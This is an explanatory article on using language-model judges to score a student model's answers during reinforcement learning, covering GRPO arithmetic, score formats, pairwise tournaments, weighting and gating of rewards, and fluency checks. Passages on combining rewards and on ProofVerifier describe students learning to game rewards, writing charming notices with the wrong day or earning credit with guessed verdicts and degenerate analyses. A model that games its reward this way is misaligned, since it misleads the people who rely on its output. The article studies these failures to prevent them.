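# Language models as judges in training, without distillation from a teacher

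## What is the difference between judging a model and teaching it?

A language model can improve by training on its own answers while a second language model, the judge, scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The method is mainly of interest for qualities that no computer program can measure, such as fluent prose or a friendly tone.

A second model can also help more directly, by writing answers for the first model to copy or by providing the probability it assigns to each possible next word. This is teaching, and its technical name is distillation. Judging and teaching are easy to confuse because in both cases one model improves with help from another, but they differ in what the second model gives the first.

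### Tokens and roles

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model computes a raw number for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns those numbers into probabilities that add up to one. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) gives it as exp(z/γ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where z is a token's raw number and γ is a setting called temperature. In a vocabulary of three tokens with raw numbers 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities at temperature 1 would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, the first token's probability would rise to 0.87. The model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draws are random, the same model gives different answers to the same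 prompt, and reinforcement learning depends on that variety.

The student is the model being trained, which papers on reinforcement learning call the policy. The reward is the number that the algorithm trains the student to increase. A judge is a language model whose scores for the student's outputs serve as the reward. A judge that decides whether a stated condition holds, such as whether a step is valid, is a verifier, though many papers also use that word for an ordinary checking program. A teacher is a model whose text or token probabilities the student learns to match.

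### One prompt, four kinds of training

Suppose the student is given the prompt "Write a friendly two-sentence notice telling tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday morning." It tends to write "The water will be off on Tuesday morning. Plan accordingly." A program can count the sentences, but it cannot reliably tell whether the notice is friendly.

The simplest remedy is to have a stronger model write the notice. The teacher produces "Hi everyone, just a quick heads-up that the water will be off on Tuesday morning. Sorry for the bother!", and training raises the probability that the student gives to each of those tokens. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the student's probability for the teacher's token. If the student gives "Hi" a probability of 0.02, the penalty is about 3.9; when training has raised that probability to 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7. *A Survey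 of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) credits Kim and Rush with this 2016 approach, called sequence-level distillation. It requires only the teacher's text. A known weakness, described in *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025), is that the student can learn the teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy.

A student can learn more from a teacher that exposes its probabilities. Suppose that after "Hi" the teacher gives "everyone" 0.6, "all" 0.3 and "neighbours" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum over all tokens of the teacher's probability times the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. Here it is about 0.50, and it would be zero if the two models gave the same probabilities. Training reduces this divergence at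 every position in the text. The student learns that "everyone" is a good choice, "all" is an acceptable second choice and "neighbours" is unlikely. The text can come from the teacher or from a fixed collection of examples.

Both methods train the student on text it did not write. When the student later works alone, it may begin with "The water will be off", an opening the teacher never used. Nothing in its training covers how to continue warmly from there, so one odd choice leads to another. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites a result from imitation learning theory that the accumulated loss can grow with the square of the text's length, but notes that for language models this is an analogy rather than a guarantee.

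On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the text, in this case its blunt notice. The teacher writes nothing and only computes the probability it assigns to each token the student chose. In a common version, each token's signal is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gave "Plan" 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is about −2.1, and training makes "Plan" less likely at that point. Song and Zheng note that a signal on the chosen token alone can suppress a bad word without identifying a better one, which is a reason to compare whole distributions instead. Agarwal and colleagues tested on-policy distillation with T5 models, using a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. The students' average gain over their starting point was 2.1 times what older distillation methods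 achieved on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic reasoning. Large developers have since adopted the method. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), for example, describes NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra as a student of more than ten specialised teachers.

In reinforcement learning from a judge's score, the student again writes the text. It drafts several notices, and the judge receives each one with the prompt and is asked whether the notice is friendly. The judge may write a paragraph of reasoning, but a small program finds the verdict in it and converts that verdict into a number, which is the only part of the judge's output that reaches the training algorithm. NVIDIA's *LLM-as-a-judge in verification*, a tutorial for its training software, gives an example in which the judge checks whether a student refused a harmless question, such as how to "kill"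 a Linux process. Helpful compliance earns 1, refusal earns 0, and a verdict that the program cannot read earns 0.5.

| Kind of training | Who writes the text | What passes to the student |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a teacher's answer | The teacher | The teacher's words |
| Matching token probabilities | The teacher, or a fixed dataset | The teacher's probabilities at every position |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's probabilities at every position of the student's own text |
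| Reinforcement learning from a judge | The student | One score for the whole answer |

In on-policy distillation, the student trains on its own outputs, but the teacher's preferences still affect every token. A judge's yes or no carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer is. Lu compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, where the player finds out who won but not which move lost the game. On-policy distillation is more like having a coach who grades each move. The single score is a serious drawback for fast training, but it helps if the student is meant to find its own way of being friendly, because no step of the training depends on how the judge would have worded the answer.

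The rest of this discussion uses "distillation" in a narrow sense, to mean training a student to match a teacher's text or token probabilities. The first three rows of the table fit that definition and the last does not. The term is disputed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes grading by its model Claude in what rivals extracted, while Interconnects' *The distillation panic* argues that such conduct is better called "jailbreaking or abuse".

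Training recipes can also combine judging and teaching. Agarwal and colleagues put a reward term and a distillation term in one objective, with a weight that sets how much each counts. A method reported as reinforcement learning from AI feedback may therefore also include distillation, and readers can tell only from the full objective.

### How scores change the student: GRPO

A score of 1 means little without something to compare it with. If every notice the student writes earns 1, there is nothing to correct. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), provides a comparison by training an extra network, typically about as large as the student, to predict the reward an answer should get. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced an alternative that needs less computation, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO draws several answers to the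 same prompt and compares each answer's score with their average.

Suppose the student writes four notices and the judge scores them 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5. Each score is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the mean, is also 0.5. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the notices advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes every token of the first two notices more likely and every token of the last two less likely. All tokens in a notice get the same advantage, including those that had nothing to do with its friendliness.

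If only one notice passes, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The passing notice gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. If all four scores are equal, every difference from the mean is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that when scores are 1 or 0, the standard deviation also sets the strength of the update. With k successes among G answers, the standard deviation is √(k(G−k))/G, and the update is this number times the contrast between the successful and failed answers. The multiplier is largest when the answers split evenly and zero when they all succeed or all fail. They also calculated the chance of such a unanimous group, which is p^G + (1−p)^G for a student that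 succeeds with probability p. With eight answers per prompt, this is under 1% when the student succeeds half the time and about 66% when it succeeds one time in twenty. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates, 44% of groups of eight would have produced no update.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples more prompts to replace them. Dr. GRPO, another variant, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The division matters more with a judge that gives graded marks than with one that answers yes or no. Marks of 8, 8, 6 and 6 out of ten produce advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, like the marks of 1 and 0 above, so it doesn't matter whether a judge is generous or strict. But marks of 7.1, 7.1, 7.0 and 7.0 produce the same advantages, so a negligible fluctuation in the judge's scoring affects training as much as a two-point difference. Without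 the division, those advantages would be only +0.05 and −0.05.

This arithmetic is the same wherever the scores come from. In the original experiment, a trained scoring model rated 64 answers to each question. GRPO raised the student's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 82.9% to 88.2%, and on the harder MATH set from 46.8% to 51.7%.

Many recipes add a KL penalty, which uses the same divergence as above for a different purpose. The algorithm keeps a frozen reference model, usually the student as it was before reinforcement learning, and compares the probabilities that the two models give to the student's tokens. It then subtracts a penalty from the objective, which grows as the two models diverge. The student can still change, but the gain in reward has to outweigh the penalty, which discourages strange text that happens to score well. *DeepSeekMath* gave the penalty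 a weight of 0.04, while *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a study of training that starts from mathematics, left it out to encourage exploration. If the reference were a stronger model, the penalty would be a form of distillation.

### From human raters to judges

A program is a better choice than a judge when it can check the answer. NVIDIA recommends programs for exact matches, multiple-choice questions and executable tests, because they are faster, cheaper and more stable. It recommends judges for assessing meaning, style and quality against a written standard. According to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning has worked very well on problems with checkable answers, and judges offer a way to extend it to other problems. Even with a judge, the answers in a group must differ in quality. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) observes that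 if a prompt is so easy or so badly matched to the student that all the answers are equally good, even an excellent judge cannot distinguish between them.

Language model judges took over a job that people used to do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a single score. The student then trains against the reward model, since no team of raters could mark every answer in a long run. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the raters with a language model for harmlessness but kept human labels for helpfulness. The model read two answers to a provocative prompt and chose the better one according to a principle from a list of around ten, and these choices helped train the reward model. They called the method reinforcement learning from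 AI feedback, and the name is still used.

They had not compared AI labels directly with human ones, but Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google did so in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). Human evaluators preferred summaries from the student trained on AI labels to those from a baseline trained on neither kind of label 71% of the time. For the student trained on human labels, the figure was 73%, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a test of harmless dialogue, 88% of answers were harmless after training on AI labels, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 64% for the baseline. Both kinds of training made summaries longer, which could have swayed the evaluators, but the gains over the baseline remained after correcting for length.

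Price also explains much of the shift to AI labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent. Its rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased. That consistency can be harmful, because a model trained on the same mistake in every batch will learn it.

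In these early systems, the language model judged answers before reinforcement learning began. Its judgments were used to train a reward model, which then scored the student's answers during reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues remark that training a reward model on AI labels can itself count as distillation, although into the reward model rather than the student. The reward model also becomes less reliable as training continues, because it learned from answers the student wrote at the start, and the student's new answers look less and less like them.

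Direct-RLAIF replaced the reward model with a language model that rated each answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. This still counts as judging under the narrow definition, because the judge's token probabilities are for the rating, not for the wording of the answer. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, and to those produced by training with a reward model built from a same-size judge's labels 60% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the judge was the same model the student had started from, so the student improved without a stronger model.

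*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that interest grew from late 2024 in giving the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular prompt. For the tenants' notice, the criteria might be whether it names the day, whether it apologises for the trouble and whether it sounds like a neighbour or a landlord.

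## How does a judge's verdict become a reward?

GRPO needs one number for each answer, but a judge produces text. Developers convert the text into a number in several ways, from reading a yes or no to running a tournament between answers. These methods differ in how well they distinguish good answers from slightly better ones, and in how many times the judge has to run.

### Words and scores

The simplest format is a yes-or-no word, which a program converts to 1 or 0. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), which uses judges across a range of subjects, instructs the judge to output only a 0 or a 1. These verdicts are easy to check by hand, but they are coarse. Eight notices form 28 pairs, and even if the judge calls four notices friendly and four unfriendly, 12 pairs are tied.

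Sometimes the program cannot find a verdict in the judge's text. NVIDIA's tutorial gives such cases a score of 0.5, which may not be neutral under GRPO. Suppose seven notices earn 1 and the verdict on the eighth is unreadable. The eighth notice gets an advantage of −2.65 whether it scores 0.5 or 0, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. The student becomes less likely to write that notice, even though it may have been friendly. It would be safer to leave the notice out of the group.

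A score from 0 to 10 has eleven levels and still takes only one call to the judge. Some developers label the levels with words instead. In *MOCC-R1* (2026), which trains a model to write counselling responses, the judge chooses "Full", "Substantial", "Weak" or "None", and a program converts these to 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.0.

Judges often give the same score to answers of different quality. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to score pairs of attempts at Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks. When the judge gave whole-number scores, 26.7% of comparisons were ties. In one pair, the task was to speed up a database query without changing its output. One attempt compared the outputs of the new and original queries on the real database, while the other did so on an altered copy and failed the hidden test. The judge's written reasoning reliably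 identified this flaw but described it as minor, and the two attempts tied in 88 of 100 runs on a scale of 1 to 5.

### Reading the judge's probabilities

A judge that writes "4" may have given that score nearly all of the probability, or only slightly more than it gave "5". The expected score reflects this difference. It is calculated by multiplying each possible score by the probability the judge gives it, then adding the results. If the judge gives one notice a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, the expected score is 4.4. A second notice with 90% on 4 and 10% on 5 gets 4.1. Both would get a 4 if the program used only the most likely score. Direct-RLAIF used expected scores in 2023, and Kwok and colleagues also average them over repeated calls and several criteria.

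For the database pair, using the expected score on the same five-point scale removed every tie. It put the correct attempt first in 69 runs and the faulty one first in 31. With 20 levels, the split was 77 to 23. The whole-number judge had put the correct attempt first in only 12 runs, but never the faulty one. Finer scores therefore introduced errors as well as information, but they were still better overall. Correct orderings outnumbered wrong ones by 38 with five levels and by 54 with 20, compared with 12 for whole-number scores.

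A similar method works for yes-or-no questions. The score is σ((log p(Yes) − log p(No))/T), where T is a temperature and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the score equals p(Yes) divided by p(Yes) + p(No). If the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6, "No" 0.3 and other tokens the remaining 0.1, the score is then 0.67.

This score separates confident judgments poorly because they crowd together near 0 and 1. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured the difference log p(Yes) − log p(No) with Mistral-7B as the judge. On average, it was about 22 higher for answers that met a criterion than for answers that did not. At a temperature of 1, differences of 10 and 20 both give scores above 0.9999. At a temperature of 10, they give 0.73 and 0.88. Changing the temperature cannot reorder answers on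 a single criterion, but it changes how much each criterion contributes when a program adds the scores for several criteria.

Fan and colleagues also tested how often the total score ranked a whole group of answers correctly, with every answer that met more criteria scoring strictly higher. With yes-or-no verdicts, this happened in 31.4% of groups on one dataset and 2.3% on a harder one. The figures were 74.6% and 13.5% with probabilities, and 75.3% and 14.9% with the raw differences. The test counts a tie as a failure, so it penalises coarse verdicts heavily.

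Probability formats avoid having to find a verdict in prose, but they require the judge's token probabilities, which the public interfaces of some leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, do not provide. Kwok and colleagues worked around this by having GPT-5.5 write an analysis and passing it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which supplied the probabilities. This method ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores, but it required a second model call.

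The wording of the judge's question can matter as much as the format. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, trained a student with 1.5 billion parameters on simulated household tasks, such as putting a heated mug on a table. A judge saw each complete attempt and scored every action in it between 0 and 1, and the algorithm added these scores to GRPO's usual advantages. One version of the question asked whether the task would succeed after the action, which had the same true answer for every action in an attempt. With this question, the judge scored actions that completed a subgoal only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing. The gap rose to 0.36 when the judge was asked whether the action had helped. The student trained with the question about success completed 69.3% of tasks, fewer than the 72.8% it completed when trained on task outcomes alone, without a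 judge. Training with the question about whether the action had helped raised this to 82.9%.

### What finer scales and repeated judging add

Kwok and colleagues measured accuracy on Terminal-Bench as the share of pairs in which the successful attempt scored higher than the failed one. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.5% as they increased the number of score tokens in the calculation from one to 20. Averaging 16 calls instead of using one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. They also replaced one general question with three narrower ones, about the task's requirements, the output and signs of errors. Together, the three questions gave an accuracy of 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for each one alone.

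Averaging repeated calls reduces random variation but doesn't correct the judge's consistent mistakes, so later calls added little. Averaging helped the whole-number judge mainly by breaking ties, which fell from 26.7% to 5.5% of comparisons over 16 calls. Even with 16 calls, that judge was only about as accurate as a single call using an expected score.

Most of the study concerns selection, where the judge picks the best of several finished answers and no model is trained. Choosing among five attempts by GPT-5.5, for example, raised its success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. In the first of two training experiments, the student Qwen3-8B learned mathematics with GRPO, and adding the judge's score to the usual reward for correct answers let it reach the same accuracy in about 10% fewer steps. The judge helped mainly early on, when all the answers to a problem were often wrong and the usual reward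 could not distinguish between them. In the second experiment, a robot-control model learned about 1.8 times as efficiently and finished with a success rate of 76% instead of 69%.

In both experiments, the judge supplemented a reward that did not depend on it. Neither experiment compared a student trained on expected scores with one trained on whole-number scores, so the gains from finer scales have been shown only for ranking answers.

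### Comparing answers with each other

A judge can also compare answers directly, because GRPO uses only the differences within a group and doesn't need absolute scores. Usually, the judge sees two answers at a time and picks the better one, and each answer's share of wins becomes its reward. The judge doesn't have to decide whether an answer deserves a 6 or a 7, but the number of calls grows quickly with group size.

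The order of presentation also affects the result. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026), a study of image generation, found that every judge it tested favoured whichever image came first. Judging each pair in both orders cancels this bias but doubles the number of judge calls. The study used an automatic preference scorer to measure how often images from models trained with GRPO beat the original model's. Training with both orders gave a win rate 3.4 percentage points higher than training with one order, and 10.2 points higher than training on ratings. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) also uses both orders and drops tied answers from training.

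A tournament needs fewer calls to the judge. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shuffles eight answers and pairs them off. The winner of each pair earns a point and advances until one answer is left, which takes seven calls. After several tournaments, a program rescales the points so that the highest-scoring answer in the group gets 1 and the lowest-scoring gets 0.

One study trained a 7-billion-parameter student to write research reports, using a 72-billion-parameter judge, and varied only how judgments became rewards. The untrained student scored 32.1 on a benchmark of research tasks. Training on a single overall score raised this to 38.6 after one pass through the data, but it fell back to 32.1 after the second. Comparing all pairs of reports gave 46.3 after the first pass and 50.6 after the second, and the best tournament gave 52.3 and 55.1.

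These figures make the tournaments look somewhat better than they are. The final scores of the ten tournament designs tested ranged from 46.0 to 55.1, and four of the designs did worse than comparing all pairs. The same model judged the training and scored the benchmark, so part of the gain may reflect that model's particular preferences. In the image study, tournaments scored 6.0 points lower than comparing every pair in both orders.

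With relative rewards, GRPO can reinforce a random choice, because a tournament produces a winner even when all eight answers are equally good. The average reward also doesn't show whether the student is improving, since the judge compares each answer only with others from the same student.

The table compares the formats for a group of eight answers and a single question.

| Format | Possible rewards | Main way it fails | Judge calls |
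|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | The program cannot find the verdict | 8 |
| Score from 0 to 10 | 11 | Different answers get the same score | 8 |
| Expected score | Continuous | The judge's probabilities are unavailable | 8 |
| Yes/no probability | Continuous | Scores crowd near 0 and 1 | 8 |
| All pairs, one order | 8 | The judge favours the first answer | 28 |
| All pairs, both orders | 15 | The two orders give conflicting verdicts | 56 |
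| Three knockout tournaments | 10 | Equal answers still produce a winner | 21 |

### Does a more accurate judge train a better student?

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how the format affects both the judge's accuracy and the student's progress. It uses two measures of how much a reward separates the answers in a group. The tie rate is the average share of answer pairs with equal rewards, and the uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every answer has the same reward.

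Their example is a group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0. Of its 28 pairs, 15 are tied (a tie rate of 53.6%), but the rewards are not all equal. GRPO would give each of the six top answers an advantage of +0.47, the answer with 0.6 an advantage of −0.28, and the answer with 0 an advantage of −2.56. The student would get a clear signal to avoid the worst answer, but would learn nothing about which of the top six was best.

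The experiments covered medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of criteria. Two small students, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, trained with GRPO under either Qwen2.5-3B or the larger GPT-OSS-20B as judge. In the standard setup, the judge considered one criterion per call and wrote a critique followed by "true" or "false". Tie rates ranged from 26% to 38% and uniformity rates from 3% to 8%. Ties were less common than they would be with a single yes-or-no question, because each reward combined the verdicts on several criteria.

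Replacing the judge's true-or-false verdict with a score from 0 to 10 lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of student, judge and subject. The students trained on scores did better in 10 of 16 comparisons: seven of eight with GPT-OSS-20B as judge, but only three of eight with the smaller judge.

In this comparison, the more accurate format did not generally train the better student. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined verdicts of three stronger models. Scoring made GPT-OSS-20B less accurate in every setting, although it usually trained better students. It made the smaller judge more accurate in three of four settings, but students trained on that judge's scores more often did worse.

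This result calls for caution. The accuracy measure gives partial credit for scores that are nearly right but none for a wrong true-or-false verdict, so it does not test the two formats in quite the same way. Many of the differences between students were about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The reference verdicts came from other models rather than doctors or scientists.

Other changes to the procedure gave a more mixed picture:

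- **Order of verdict and critique.** Writing the verdict before the critique produced the best average result in 12 of 16 settings, including all eight with the smaller judge (one of them a tie). It also gave the highest accuracy in five of eight. The researchers suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to a mistaken verdict. That cannot explain why a verdict followed by a critique beat a verdict alone, since the critique comes too late to change anything. The request for a critique in the prompt may have made the difference.
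- **Judging all criteria in one call.** This saves calls, but it lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and gave better students in only six of 16 comparisons. The smaller judge said "true" more often, especially for criteria early or in the middle of the list. On science questions, its uniformity rate rose from 4.7% to 25.3% with one student and from 2.6% to 33.8% with the other.

Ties may matter less than the arithmetic of GRPO suggests. In one medical setting, asking GPT-OSS-20B for only a verdict, without a critique, raised the share of groups with identical rewards from 6.2% to 38.8% early in training. Such groups give the student no training signal in GRPO, yet its scores on two medical tests barely changed, at 0.323 and 0.262 without the critique and 0.321 and 0.261 with it.

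### Combining several rewards

Most training runs use more than one reward. Suppose a program checks whether the tenants' notice gives the right day, and a judge scores its style from 0 to 1. Answer A gives the right day and gets 0.6 for style, while answer B gives the wrong day but gets 1.

With equal weights, A, the correct notice, scores 0.8 and B scores 0.5. If the day has weight w and style has weight 1 − w, A scores 0.6 + 0.4w and B scores 1 − w, so B scores higher when w is below 2/7, or about 0.29. With w = 0.2, for example, A gets 0.68 and B gets 0.80, so the student learns to write charming notices that give the wrong day.

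Multiplying the two scores gives A 0.6 and B 0. Style can't compensate for a score of zero, however much weight it has, but it can still compensate for a partial error. If the check gave half marks for the right day with the wrong time, a notice with that error and perfect style would score 0.5, ahead of a fully correct notice with 0.4 for style.

*MOCC-R1* uses a softer version of the product. Its main reward measures the quality of the counselling response. A judge's score for consistent reasoning can reduce that reward, but only to a fixed fraction of it. A response with no quality reward gets nothing. According to the paper, adding the two instead could give a coherent but poor response too much reward.

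A pass/fail gate counts one reward only if another reaches a threshold. If style counts only when the day is right, A still averages 0.8, but B gets 0 whatever the weights are. A gate can also apply to the whole reward. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) trains a model to sort research into four tiers, and rewards an answer only if the tier implied by its reasoning matches the final tier it gives.

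Multiplying scores, or using one as a gate, more often gives every answer in a group the same reward. If all eight notices give the wrong day, all eight get 0 and the student learns nothing about style from them. Averaging the scores would still teach it style, but from notices that tenants should never receive.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared weights with gates. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within the limit. Staying within the limit was much easier to learn, and the model learned this first, at the expense of correctness. Halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how often answers ran over, and only cutting it to a quarter had a clear effect. When they gave the length reward only to correct answers, accuracy on a set of competition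 problems rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2%.

### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO normally adds each answer's rewards and then compares the totals within the group, which loses information. Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards and two answers. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the advantages are −1 and +1. They are the same if the other answer earns both rewards, because the standard deviation doubles along with the difference. Adding the rewards can also let one whose values vary widely dominate the total, according to *Decomposer* (2026), a study of converting music into programs.

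GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization) reverses the order. It first normalises each reward separately, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the standard deviation for that reward, then adds the results, optionally with weights. In the example, an answer that earns one reward gets +1 and an answer that earns both gets +2. A final normalisation over the whole training batch keeps the advantages from growing as the number of rewards increases.

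Normalising each reward separately still leaves some groups with no training signal. Liu and colleagues mention three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another. The totals are equal, so GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. GDPO does the same when the rewards have equal weights, because the two sets of advantages cancel exactly.

The same thing happens to the two notices if they form a group of their own. For the day, A gets +1 and B gets −1. For style, A gets −1 and B gets +1, since normalisation treats a gap of 0.4 like a gap of 1. With equal weights, both sums are zero. B wins if style has more than half the weight, whereas under a plain average style needed more than 71%. GDPO therefore makes it easier for style to outweigh an error, unless the developer adds a gate. With the gate, B's style score becomes 0, and the advantages are +2 for A and −2 for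 B.

The mathematics experiment supports using both. With the gate in place, GDPO reached 57.7% accuracy with 12.3% of answers over the limit, better than gated GRPO on both measures. In a tool-calling test, GDPO raised a small student's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correctly formatted output from 76.3% to 80.7%. When the student was instead trained with Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by the standard deviation, it never learned the format.

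Programs computed all the rewards in those experiments. Yang and colleagues tried GDPO with a judge's scores on separate criteria, and the results were less steady. GDPO scored lower than GRPO after one pass through the data (40.6 versus 42.8) but higher after the second (50.7 versus 41.2).

Fixed weights are also a problem because some rewards stop being useful before others. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to act as a judge and found that it learned the required format within about 50 steps, while its verdicts kept becoming more accurate. Once every answer has the right format, the format reward no longer distinguishes between them. *JudgePanel* raises the weight of any reward whose average is below a target and lowers it, more slowly, once the average passes the target.

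Giving every criterion equal influence can make a reward rank answers less accurately. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's reward gain as its average score on answers that satisfy it minus its average score on answers that don't. If a judge separates friendly from unfriendly notices by 0.8 but neighbourly from official ones by only 0.1, friendliness has eight times the influence at equal weights. When they rescaled Mistral-7B's raw scores to equalise the gains, using the true labels, the share of groups in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion. GDPO divides by a standard deviation instead, which carries a similar risk when a judge's scores on a criterion barely vary and the variation is mostly noise. Fan and colleagues' alternative limits how far any one criterion can separate two answers and leaves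 smaller differences unchanged. It ranked answers more accurately than the other methods they compared, and as a GRPO reward it produced the highest score on a writing benchmark.

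## Can a judge improve fluency?

*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) defines fluent text as natural, grammatical and easy to read, as though a native speaker had written it. Fluent text also stays in the language the reader asked for and doesn't get stuck repeating itself or break down into garbled words. It can still be wrong. "The water will be off on Wednesday" is fluent even if the shutoff is on Tuesday.

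A program can detect some fluency failures, for example by counting repeated phrases or measuring how much of an answer is in the right script. Checking whether a sentence sounds natural needs a judge, because a program can't do it reliably.

### How rewards for correct answers damage fluency

Suppose a tenant asks which day the water will be off, and a program scores an answer 1 if it names Tuesday and 0 otherwise. The student writes four answers. Two name Tuesday, but one is "It will be off on Tuesday" and the other is "Tuesday the off is, so Tuesday, Tuesday." The remaining two are well written but name Wednesday. GRPO gives the garbled answer the same advantage as the good one, so it makes every token in the garbled answer more likely and the tokens in the two well-written Wednesday answers less likely.

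The Indian company Gnani.AI saw a large effect of this kind when it trained a model for English and eight Indian languages (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*). The model was trained on four kinds of checkable task: mathematics, multiple-choice questions, structured data and office tools. There was no reward for using the right language and no KL penalty. Accuracy on the MATH problems rose from 48.7% to 84.8%, but on questions about passages in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. During training, English answers had earned 0.17 more reward on average, mostly on the structured-data and office tasks, and the model came to use English on other tasks where it was the wrong language.

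The model could probably still read the passages. Among its answers in the right script, the exact-match rate rose from 23.2% to 51.5%. By then, however, only 5.4% of its answers were in the right script, and those may have been to easier questions.

In a sibling run, a program added a reward for the share of the answer's words in the requested script and a penalty for repetition. English answers then made up 15.3% of the total. The run also included new instruction-following tasks, so the script reward may not explain all of the improvement, but this fix did not require a judge.

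### Screening out malformed text

*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to enforce a minimum standard of fluency. It trained students with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters to decide whether mathematical proofs were correct. The student wrote a long analysis ending in "True" or "False", and the basic reward depended only on that last word, so a student could earn it half the time by guessing at random, however bad its analysis was.

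Training sometimes collapsed. Shortly beforehand, the student's analyses began to repeat phrases, break off to interrupt themselves or jump to a verdict. In one example, the student kept reconsidering whether to print "True" or "True or False", complained vaguely about several steps of the proof and then correctly rejected it. Rewarding such an analysis makes similar ones more likely. In the collapses that Yang and colleagues inspected, severe degradation often followed these signs within about 5 to 10 training steps.

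They therefore had DeepSeek-V3.1 check each analysis for loops, repetition, irrelevant insertions and abrupt conclusions. If it found any of these, the analysis received no credit, even when the verdict was right. This check is a gate, like those that count a style score only when the facts are correct.

Each proof already had a label saying whether it was correct, so the fluency judge was not asked to re-solve the problem. Checking the mathematics again would mainly have added the judge's own errors. There would have been many, since DeepSeek-V3.1 classified only 69.6% of a held-out set of proofs correctly, compared with 71.6% for the smallest student before training. Spotting a loop is much easier than checking a proof, so the researchers could turn off the judge's step-by-step reasoning.

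In one stretch of training, the judge flagged between 0.6% and 2.0% of outputs. Manual inspection gave true positive and true negative rates of about 96%. These rates seem to mean that 96% of the flagged outputs were malformed and 96% of the unflagged ones were sound. Under the usual definitions, the judge would have caught 96% of malformed outputs and passed 96% of sound ones, but wrongly flagging the other 4% of sound outputs would have put the flagged share above 2.0% of all outputs.

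On that reading, about 4% of the unflagged outputs were malformed, which is more than the judge caught. The judge rarely penalized good writing, but if the inspected sample was typical, it caught only between an eighth and a third of the malformed text.

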